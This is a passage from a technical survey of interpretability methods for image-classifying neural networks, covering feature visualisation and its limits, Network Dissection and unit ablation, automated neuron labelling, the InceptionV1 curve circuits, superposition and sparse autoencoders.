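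Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, addressed this by changing the starting image. They recorded how each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class activated the 4,096 neurons of a late layer in a version of AlexNet. They used these activations to place the photographs as points on a plane, with similar photographs close together, and divided the points into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre, pixel by pixel, and started the optimisation from that blurry average instead of from noise.

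The grocery-store unit then produced separate pictures of produce, a checkout scene and a shopfront, and the bell pepper unit produced pictures of red, yellow and green peppers, alone and in groups. For two of the grocery-store pictures, the network ranked custard apple and fig first, respectively, and grocery store second. Maximising a class's score with regularisation and a chosen starting point therefore does not ensure that the class scores highest.

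For hidden units, they clustered the 1,000 validation images that activated each unit most. The resulting pictures hardly differed in the first two convolutional layers. From the third layer on they differed in pose and colour, and in higher layers they could show quite different objects. This is evidence that a single picture describes a unit less well in later layers than in early ones. The number of pictures doesn't show how many preferences a unit has, because the researcher chooses to make ten clusters and the method returns ten pictures even for a unit with one preference.

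*Feature Visualization* gets variety without sorting photographs. It optimises several images at once and subtracts a term that grows with their similarity. To measure similarity, it computes for each image a table with the entries

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ aⱼ,

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of channels i and j at one position and the sum runs over all positions. The table records which channels are active together regardless of where, so it captures texture more than layout. The penalty is the cosine similarity between the tables of each pair of images, which is the cosine of the angle between them, as in the linear case above.

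For one unit in the module mixed4a, plain optimisation gave an image with eyes and downward curves, apparently the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the common element was fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. The article warns that the penalty can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, just to make the images differ. For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars, which no single description covers.

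*Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* supplements the best image in another way, by showing the directions in which that image can change with little effect on the unit. These directions show how the unit responds to images near the best one, which the best image alone does not show.

### Do visualisations activate a network as photographs do?

An optimised image can activate a unit much more strongly than anything in normal use does. Bladon and Bent's best face image raised the predicted activity of the face region to about 0.34, roughly four times the value for a photograph of a face. In colour images, part of the effect came from a fine texture laid over the face.

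In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in a standard ResNet-50. The gap was smaller in a version trained to resist adversarial examples, where a few photographs even activated a unit slightly more than its visualisation did. The researchers asked whether visualisations produce extra activation because they contain more of what is in photographs or because of something else. Photographs of cats share paws and fur, so they should activate some of the same units as the network processes them. If a visualisation of "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate those units too.

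They tested this on InceptionV1, using the 2017 method to visualise class units. They chose class units because it is clear in advance what these should respond to, which is not the case for hidden units. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and discarded photographs that the network misclassified. At every layer they compared the activations for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with a visualisation of its class.

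Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each activation in a layer with its rank and asks how closely two images produce the same ranking. If four activations are 0, 2, 5 and 9 for one image and 1, 3, 4 and 20 for another, the order is identical and the correlation is 1, although the values differ. Unrelated rankings give about 0. They then rescaled the result for each layer:

similarity = (v − d) / (s − d),

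where s is the average correlation for photographs of the same class, d the average for different classes, and v the average for visualisations with photographs of their class. If s were 0.5, d 0.3 and v 0.32, the similarity would be 0.1. A value of 1 means that the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

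The similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, a visualisation of "cat" was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. Similarity rose only in the last third, where some rise is unsurprising because the optimiser had maximised a unit in the last layer. Two other measures of correlation showed the same pattern.

The network was never trained on synthetic images, so visualisations might activate it differently from photographs just because they are unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with NINCO, a set of photographs of things that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same NINCO class still activated the network much more similarly than visualisations and photographs did. Unfamiliar content alone therefore does not explain the result, unless visualisations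 differ far more from the training images than NINCO photographs do.

Layout might account for part of the difference between photographs and visualisations. The largest layer contributes 802,816 values per image, one for each of 64 channels at every position of a 112×112 grid, so the ranking depends on where things are as well as what they are. Photographs tend to show one object near the middle, while visualisations scatter fragments over the whole frame. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing the images could show whether the features themselves differ or mainly their arrangement.

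The experiment also covers only one network, ten classes and the last layer's units, whereas researchers mostly use feature visualisation on hidden units. Passing the test would not prove an image trustworthy either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs show every cow on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would pass the test but still misrepresent the unit.

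They recommend that anyone proposing a new method run the test. It is not yet known whether MACO or *VITAL* would do better than the 2017 recipe. This can't be judged from their scores for realism and recognition, because an image can reach the right final answer through unusual activity in the middle layers. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) came closer to answering this in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*. They used MACO to picture the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction, then measured how well the picture preserved the features behind that prediction. All their scores were fairly high for ResNets, but those for a vision transformer were very low until the researchers optimised the outputs of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. So the same optimiser can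 give a faithful picture or a poor one depending on what it maximises.

### Predicting a unit from its extremes

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what any method of this kind could achieve in principle. Suppose a reader knows which images activate a unit most and least, knows the two activations, M and m, and must predict the activation for some other image. Guessing the midpoint, (m + M)/2, is never wrong by more than half the range, (M − m)/2. They proved that for many kinds of function no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because any rule will be wrong by at least half the range for some function with the same two extremes.

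Two units can share the same visualisation and still respond very differently to a photograph. For example, one unit's response might be x and the other's x¹⁰, where x measures how close an image is to the visualisation, from 0 to 1. Both responses are smallest at x = 0, where they equal 0, and largest at x = 1, where they equal 1. For a photograph at x = 0.8, the first unit's response is 0.8 and the second's is only 0.11. Someone who knows only the extremes cannot tell which unit it is, and a guess of 0.45 would miss both responses by about 0.35.

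The proof uses a more extreme pair of functions. One stays at m until halfway between the two extreme inputs, then climbs to M. The other reaches M by the halfway point and stays there. At the halfway point, one function equals m and the other equals M, so any single guess is wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

Knowing more about the function helps surprisingly little, as the table shows.

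| What the reader knows about the function | Can the reader reliably predict its value? | Can the reader reliably tell whether it is nearer M or m? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
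| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions, the unavoidable error that Geirhos and colleagues prove is a quarter of the range instead of half.

The failure for linear functions depends on how the image is limited. Under a fixed norm, which Erhan and colleagues used, the best image for a linear filter is the filter itself, scaled to that norm, so it keeps the proportions of the weights. The theorem instead confines each pixel to values between 0 and 1. The best image then sets pixels with positive weights to 1 and pixels with negative weights to 0, so it does not show how large the weights are. With two pixels, for example, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have their lowest value, 0,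 at (0, 1) and their highest, 1, at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) they give 1 and 0 respectively. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a suitable regulariser could restore reliable prediction for linear functions.

The theorem concerns guarantees, and a method without a guarantee may still work most of the time. For every unit that a reader predicts correctly, there is another function that the same reader would get wrong, but a trained network may not contain that function. Geirhos and colleagues pose how often training produces such functions as an open problem, and they stress that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce. However, people who see these images do predict a unit's response to photographs better than chance, at least when choosing between a very strong and a very weak response.

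Some units may also be easier to interpret than others. For 84 units of InceptionV1, Geirhos and colleagues measured how sharply the gradient turned during the first steps of optimisation. The less it turned, the better people could interpret the unit (a rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no relation to interpretability. They call the evidence preliminary.

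They advise using feature visualisation to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always together with other methods, such as examining real images from the dataset. They also show that whoever controls a model can make its visualisations misleading, so the visualisations are unsuitable as evidence for an outside auditor.

The fur unit is an example of the recommended use of visualisation. One visualisation suggested that the unit responds to dog heads, varied visualisations suggested fur, and photographs then supported fur. But the photographs that activate a unit most are also extremes, and the theorem extends to them. Two units can share their top ten photographs and differ on nearly everything else, so the check is stronger if it also includes photographs that activate the unit moderately or not at all.

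## How many units stand for something people can name?

Naming units by looking at the photographs that activate them most is slow, and two people may give the same unit different names. It also doesn't measure how well a name fits the images nobody looked at. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the viewer with a fixed procedure that compares each unit's activity with labelled regions across a whole dataset, which lets researchers count the units in a layer that match a concept.

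### Matching a unit to a concept

The procedure needs images in which the position of each concept is known. Bau and colleagues merged several existing datasets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels outline the concept pixel by pixel, but those for scenes and textures apply to whole images, and a program assigned the colour names. For each unit, the steps are as follows:

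1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image by interpolating between its values.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
5. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the marked region and the concept's region, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them. The result is called intersection over union, or IoU.
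6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided it exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a unit's region covers 100 pixels, a concept's region covers 150, and they share 50. Together they cover 100 + 150 − 50 = 200 pixels, so the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25. (The real calculation adds up the pixels from all relevant images before dividing.) A score of 0.25 is very good, more than six times the threshold. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the paper, singles out units for buses and aeroplanes because they score above 0.25.

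The threshold is lenient. If both regions cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 is enough, so 92 of the unit's marked pixels may lie on something else. But a much stricter threshold would rule out large concepts. A unit's marked region covers only about 0.5% of all pixels, so its IoU with a concept that covers 10% of them is at most about 0.005/0.10 = 0.05, even if every marked pixel lies on the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of matched units but not the ranking of the networks. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing networks than as absolute figures.

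### Counts by layer and architecture

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied a variant of the method to a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They marked the top 1% of positions instead of the top 0.5%, and used a segmentation network to outline the concepts. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 93 different concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, units matched 70 concepts, with far fewer objects (28) but slightly more parts (25).

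One unit in the last layer matched "aeroplane" with an IoU of 0.09. The training labels included "airfield" and "hangar" but not aeroplanes. To check the match on new data, the researchers used the unit's peak activation to separate ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from its other classes. The balanced accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A unit can therefore be a fairly reliable detector even if its IoU looks low.

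Bau, Zhou and colleagues also used an AlexNet trained on scenes to check whether people accepted the names. They began with the units whose top image patches people had been able to describe convincingly. Raters then judged whether Network Dissection's label described most of 15 highlighted patches. The table combines their results with the breakdown by type in the longer paper.

| Convolutional layer | Units | Units people could interpret | Of these: colour, texture or material | Of these: part, object or scene | Labels that raters accepted |
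|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 100 | 26 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 110 | 137 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 100 | 158 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 43 | 151 | 71% |

The last column covers only the units that people could interpret. In the fifth layer, 71% of 194 is about 138 units, just over half the layer. In the first layer, the same calculation gives about 21 of 96. Raters accepted 91% of human-written descriptions for the fifth layer, so the automatic labels were somewhat worse than human ones.

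ResNet matched the most concepts in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet (a network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones), VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes matched more concepts than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising the objects in a scene helps to identify the scene.

The ranking partly reflects the number of units. When the researchers tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units and replaced its fully connected layers with average pooling, the network matched many more concepts at nearly the same accuracy. VGG ranks first relative to its number of units. Training also affects the number of matched concepts. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced that number in AlexNet, while accuracy rose slightly from 50.0% to 50.5%.

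### Are single units special?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in 2013 that the top images for a random weighted sum of units resemble one another as much as those for a single unit do. If random sums matched concepts as well as single units do, there would be little reason to study single units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They treated the activations at each position as a point in a space with one axis per unit, and rotated the axes at random. Each new axis is then a weighted sum of all 256 units.

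Rotating the outputs of two units, a and b, by 45 degrees gives (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. If a responds to trees and b to cars, the first new output is high for either, while the second is high for cars and negative for trees. The next layer can reverse the rotation, so a network with rotated axes can classify images exactly as before.

After the rotation, the layer matched 80% fewer concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Single units therefore match nameable concepts much better than random directions do. In the longer paper, the researchers also retrained AlexNet's fully connected layers, reaching 51.9% accuracy with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. This shows that later layers can learn the task almost equally well from activations that match few concepts.

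Top images can hide this difference. Zhou and colleagues found a random sum whose top patches consistently showed heads, but its IoU across the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit for heads. The experiment does not settle whether more carefully chosen directions would match concepts better than single units do. Sparse autoencoders, covered in a later section, search for such directions.

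### Silencing units

To test whether a matched unit affects classification, researchers set its activation to zero for every image, then measure the network's accuracy without retraining.

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues silenced VGG-16's 512 last-layer units one at a time to find which mattered most for recognising ski resorts. The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The team then silenced groups of units and tested the network on new images. For ski resorts, they used a balanced test of whether the network could tell them from all other scenes.

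| Units silenced | Accuracy for "ski resort" (chance: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for other scenes. Silencing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while silencing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the network breaks scene recognition into simpler problems, such as detecting snow.

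An earlier study seems to contradict this. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for buses and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

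Morcos and colleagues silenced units in three networks and compared each unit's selectivity with the damage caused by silencing it. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that effect came from early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. There was also no sign that selective units mattered more in a ResNet trained on ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units or on activation maximisation might be misleading.

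Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed how both results can hold. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they silenced a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. When each class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so a loss of 23 points on one class lowers it by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Morcos and colleagues measured performance over all classes, which such a loss barely changes.

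For more than half the units in that layer, silencing the unit lowered at least one class's score by over 10 points. Some of these losses may be chance, since the largest of 365 changes is likely to be sizeable even if the unit does little. But chance would not explain why the affected classes match what the unit responds to. For example, silencing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered the waterfall class's score by 50 points and also harmed fountains and hot springs. Across units, high selectivity predicted a larger loss on the worst-affected class.

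The two lines of work also measured different properties. A unit that detects snow may help identify ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so it can match the concept "snow" well but have low class selectivity. In VGG-16, the units with the highest IoU tended to be important to many classes. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not measured selectivity for features such as snow, and that their result might not apply to that kind of selectivity.

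*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that if several units carry the same information, silencing one may do little damage even though the information matters. Silencing also shows only what a trained network relies on, which may differ from what it needed to learn. In experiments described in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. They found that networks do not need it, and that reducing it can make them more robust to corrupted images.

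### Naming units automatically

Network Dissection needs an outline for every concept it can assign. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, replaces the outlines with CLIP, a network trained to score how well a text fits an image. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025), which adapts the method to breast X-rays, describes the procedure. CLIP scores every image in a set against every term in a list of concepts. The researchers record a unit's activations on the same images and label the unit with the concept whose scores follow those activations most closely. The list can contain any words, but it must still be prepared in advance.

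MILAN (2022), by Hernandez and colleagues, describes units without a preset list of concepts. The researchers collected human descriptions of what units respond to and trained a captioning network on them. The network then writes a phrase for a new unit. They checked its phrases against descriptions written by people. In MAIA (2024), by Shaham and colleagues, a language model that can process images uses software tools to experiment on a unit. It can find photographs that activate the unit, generate new images, edit them and observe the response before it chooses a label. To check the labels, the researchers compared the unit's activations on generated images that fitted the label and on ones that didn't.

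*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows with a simple example that the usual checks are weaker than they look. In the example, a unit whose correct label is "pet" is active for two photographs of dogs and one of a cat, and inactive for a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that activate the unit | IoU |
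|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raters who see only a unit's top images measure the share of those images that fit the label. If the unit responds to pets, "animal" scores as perfectly as "pet", so this measure doesn't penalise labels that are too broad. Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect both relied on checks of this kind. Measuring the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit has the opposite fault, because "dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet". Checks that use images generated from the label also tend to favour labels that are too specific, because they don't test whether the unit responds to other things that the correct label would cover.

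Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 measures by removing half the images correctly assigned to a concept, or adding as many wrong ones, and checking whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both tests, including IoU and the ordinary correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the concept. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes improving human checks by showing raters images from the unit's whole range of activation. Choosing the most informative images makes this about 30 times cheaper than choosing them evenly.

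In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a label for a unit, an image generator produces pictures matching the label, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the label's score. The language model receives the scores and proposes another label, for ten rounds. For one unit, the best label in an initial vocabulary was "pool table", but pictures of weightlifting activated it more strongly.

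For 100 units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE's labels scored 0.97 on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect. The score is the probability that a generated picture of the label activates the unit more than a comparison image does. This measure is among those that failed the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, and LINE optimises much the same thing that it measures.

The researchers also report the correlation between a unit's activation and how well each image fits the unit's label, as rated by a network similar to CLIP. The correlation averaged only about 0.08 for LINE and 0.03 for CLIP-Dissect. Errors in the ratings may partly explain these low values. Still, a label can do very well on generated pictures and predict little about a unit's activity across other images.

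### Where the names go wrong

The most obvious problem with Network Dissection is that it can only choose from Broden's concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores poorly if its concept is missing. Such a unit may also get the wrong name. For example, one unit in InceptionV1's module mixed3b best matches "cat" but appears to detect whiskers that point left. Other units in the module seem to respond to curves or boundaries but weakly match objects, although detectors for whole objects are unlikely so early in the network.

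A larger vocabulary brings other errors. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on a ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect captured some concepts that Network Dissection missed, but it also produced labels as abstract as "fostering" and "bibliographic". In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues object more generally to measuring interpretability by matches with listed concepts. A person may easily understand a curve detector even if it matches no concept on the list.

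Many units are also polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. Zhou, Bau and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit that is active on both white ellipsoids and jet aircraft. The unit may be responding to something they share, such as a pale rounded shape, or to two separate things. IoU does not reliably identify such units. If a unit's region consists of 100 pixels on one concept and 100 on another, and covers both completely, its IoU with each is 100/200 = 0.5. Network Dissection would name the unit after one of the concepts and count it as an excellent detector.

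A polysemantic unit responds to several concepts, so a name that covers only one of them is too specific. Checks with generated images tend to miss this kind of error. LINE keeps the scores of all the labels it tried, so a researcher can see whether unrelated labels also scored highly. Colin and colleagues study directions from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. They attribute polysemantic units to superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units.

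Finally, a high IoU doesn't show that the network uses the unit for the concept in its name. Silencing the snow unit in VGG-16 shows that the network needs that unit to recognise ski resorts, but the result would be the same if the unit responded to any large white surface, as long as ski resorts usually contain one. Distinguishing between snow and white surfaces requires images that contain one without the other, such as snow in shadow or a white wall. Zaigrajew and colleagues partly address this by using an image generator to remove the named concept from a picture and measuring how far the unit's activation falls.

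## Can a network's computation be read from its weights?

Even an accurate name for a unit describes only which images activate it. The weights determine why those images activate it and what later layers do with the result. Beyond the first layer, interpreting a weight requires knowing what the unit at its input responds to. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI therefore tried to work out what the units respond to and then read the weights between them.

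They chose InceptionV1, the 2014 network also known as GoogLeNet. Their results appeared as a series of short articles in the online journal Distill, which put the network at around 10,000 units, few enough for a group to go through one by one. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the approach with three claims they called speculative. The first is that a network consists of understandable features, such as "a curve in this orientation", each represented by a direction in a layer's activations, which is a weighted combination of units or, in the simplest case, a single unit. The second is that the weights connecting features form circuits, which people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

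In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk on the project, Olah (2020) compared the task to reading a program that lists variables such as "is_curve" and "is_dog" but omits their definitions, which the weights supply. The team used feature visualisations as the variable names because a small picture is easier to remember than a number.

### Weights as pictures

A 5×5 convolution has 25 weights between each earlier unit and each later unit, one for each position in the window, and these can be displayed as a small picture. Activity in the earlier unit at a given position excites the later unit if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

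One unit in the module mixed3a responds to short curves, and one in the next module, mixed3b, responds to longer curves in the same orientation. The positive weights between them form an arc with the shape of the longer curve, and the weights around the arc are zero or slightly negative. The later unit therefore responds most when the earlier one detects a short curve at every point along the arc. When an earlier unit responds to curves facing the opposite way, its weights to the later unit are negative along the arc.

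The picture is an approximation, because InceptionV1 doesn't connect these units directly. A 1×1 convolution first reduces the earlier layer to a small number of intermediate channels, which are the input to the 5×5 convolution. To get a single weight, the researchers multiplied the weights along each path and added up the products. Suppose an earlier unit feeds two intermediate channels with weights 0.5 and −0.2, and the later unit's weights for these channels are 2 and 1 at some position. The combined weight is (0.5 × 2) + (−0.2 × 1) = 0.8. But this ignores the ReLU between the two convolutions. When the ReLU sets the second channel to zero, the effective weight is 1.

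### Do the curve detectors detect curves?

The project's main test case was a family of ten units in mixed3b that seem to respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. Olah and colleagues chose curves as an intermediate case. Nearly everyone agrees that networks detect edges, but many researchers are sceptical that they detect things like ears and cars.

Maximising the activation of any of these units produces a picture of a curve, even with the extra term that rewards variety. The optimiser keeps only patterns that raise the activation, so the units can't be responding only to something that often appears alongside curves in photographs. The result also makes a second, equally strong preference unlikely. But this method tests only the peak of a unit's response, and Geirhos and colleagues proved that two units can share a peak and differ everywhere else.

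The researchers therefore sampled ImageNet images at every level of activation for one unit, number 379. The unit was active in about 11% of cases. Curves like the one in its visualisation activated it most strongly, while curves that were too flat, tilted or interrupted activated it more weakly. Where the input to the ReLU was close to zero, the images mostly showed straight lines or no curve at all. The most negative inputs came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. This gradual decline is evidence against the possibility that the unit responds to curves only at its peak and to something else at lower activations.

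One of the researchers, Nick Cammarata, also sorted more than 800 of these images by hand without seeing the activations. Images that strongly activated the unit nearly always contained a suitable curve. Strong activations are rare, however, and only a small share of the images that activated the unit weakly contained curves. When the researchers weighted each image by its activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output. They attribute much of the remainder to noise and labelling errors. Cammarata had missed faint curves in some images, and after hundreds of images he saw afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. Even so, the 55% figure is weaker evidence that the unit detects curves than its top images are.

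Photographs also can't fully separate curves from the objects that have them. Many of the images that activate unit 379 most are of clocks. The researchers therefore drew their own curves and varied the radius, orientation, colour and background. A simple drawing could raise a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, so the unit can activate strongly without a clock. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour made little difference, but they responded much less to straight lines and sharp corners. One weakness was that barely visible changes in radius or orientation could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

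As the researchers rotated a photograph of a curve, one unit gradually became inactive while the unit for the next orientation became active. The ten units therefore detect the same pattern at different orientations, rather than ten different curved patterns.

Olah and colleagues accept that these tests could miss a rare stimulus. Reading the weights is a check that doesn't depend on the choice of images, because any second cause of activation would have to act through the unit's incoming weights. They found no sign of a second cause, but they did not understand the role of many small weights, whose effects can add up. They also found that the later units with strong weights from the curve detectors include units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces.

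### From edges to curves

The curve detectors are only five layers from the pixels, counting each Inception module as one layer, so the whole chain can be followed. It starts with edge filters like the one in the first section, which gave 3 for an edge from dark to bright and, after the ReLU, 0 for its mirror image. InceptionV1's first-layer filters mostly come in pairs with opposite signs. A second-layer unit that adds the outputs of such a pair gets 3 + 0 for one edge and 0 + 3 for its mirror image, so it responds to the edge whichever side is dark.

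In the third layer, 3×3 filters join edges into lines and very small curves. Units in mixed3a combine these into larger curves, but still respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The full curve detectors in mixed3b no longer have this weak response. The negative weights described above would explain why, since a curve facing the opposite way activates earlier units that inhibit the detector.

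The pictures of the weights rotate with each detector's preferred orientation. If two detectors' preferred curves differ by a 90-degree turn, so do their arcs of positive weights. Anyone who understands one of the ten units therefore understands most of the other nine.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested this account by building curve detectors from it. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, following the team's description of the algorithm. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, these detectors responded much like the trained ones. The algorithm the researchers read from the weights is therefore enough to detect curves in roughly the way InceptionV1 does. The trained units may also do other things, and the two sets of detectors may respond differently to photographs.

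Researchers can also test a circuit by editing it. Over several layers, InceptionV1 has separate units for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. The two groups inhibit each other, and a later unit combines them to respond to heads facing either way. Olah reports that when the team removed the unit for a head and neck facing right, the network misclassified animals facing right. This specific error had been predicted from the weights, and a successful prediction is stronger evidence than a plausible interpretation of an image.

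### High-low frequency detectors

People expect a vision system to detect curves, so researchers might find curve detectors partly because they are looking for them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of units that the researchers had not expected. Fifteen units in mixed3a respond when one side of their window contains fine detail and the other is smooth or blurred. Each unit responds to this pattern at a particular orientation. In photographs, the pattern often occurs where a sharp object meets an out-of-focus background, such as a hummingbird's head feathers against blurred surroundings. The units also respond where there is no boundary between objects, such as at the text of a watermark.

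The weights show that the strongest inputs to all these detectors come from the same two groups of third-layer units, one responding to fine texture and the other to coarse. The fine-texture group excites each detector on one side of the window and inhibits it on the other, and the coarse-texture group does the reverse. The detectors differ only in how these sides are arranged.

In mixed3b, these units mainly contribute to detecting the boundaries of objects, which eight of the 20 units most strongly connected to the family help to do. These boundary units often respond in the same way whichever side has the fine detail, which makes sense because either side of a boundary could be in focus.

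### Why reading the weights stalled

This method needs each unit to have one meaning, but many units are polysemantic, meaning they have several. Unit 55 of module mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected units each have five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The weight alone doesn't show which of the 25 matter.

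One circuit gives a clue about why such mixtures occur. The module mixed4c has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its area and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no car unit, and the car signal is spread over several units that mainly detect dogs. Because the network had already separated cars from dogs, the mixture can't be due to a failure to tell them apart.

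Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it saves units as long as the features sharing them rarely occur together. For example, suppose a layer has four units and each feature activates two of them. Four units form six pairs, so the layer can represent six features, and each unit responds to three of them. To detect the feature on units 1 and 2, a unit in the next layer can use the weights 1, 1, −1 and −1. That feature then gives 1 + 1 = 2, while the feature on units 1 and 3 gives 1 − 1 = 0.

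The scheme fails when two features with no units in common appear together. If the feature on units 1 and 3 appears with the feature on units 2 and 4, all four units are active. The feature on units 1 and 2 and the feature on units 3 and 4 would together produce the same activations, so later layers could not distinguish the two pairs. Cars and dogs can share units with little confusion because few photographs show both in the same place.

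### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curves

If a layer stores its features in superposition, researchers who want to read the weights have to find the features' directions first. A sparse autoencoder learns them from a large number of recorded activations. It approximates each activation as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where x is the list of activations of all the units at one position, b is a constant bias, dᵢ is a learned direction and fᵢ(x) is the amount of that direction present. Training reduces the difference between x and the sum, but also penalises the total of the fᵢ, multiplied by a coefficient λ. As a result, most of the fᵢ are zero for any one x. In the four-unit example, an autoencoder with six directions could describe the activations (1, 1, 0, 0) with a single direction, although two units are active.

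Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this to the first five layers of the network that Olah's team had studied. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b leave gaps, ranges of orientation that none of them covers well. Using the same drawn curves as the original researchers, Gorton found directions that closely match the known detectors and others that fill several of the gaps. The layer therefore contains information about these curves, but it is spread over many units, so researchers missed it when they looked at units one by one.

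The original team had also found units in mixed3b that respond to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented one of these units mainly with three directions, one for each curve and one for both together. Gorton suspected that the third direction was an error in the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. The double-curve direction became weaker and the single-curve directions stronger. This supports the suspicion, but also shows that the features an autoencoder finds depend on λ, which the researcher chooses.

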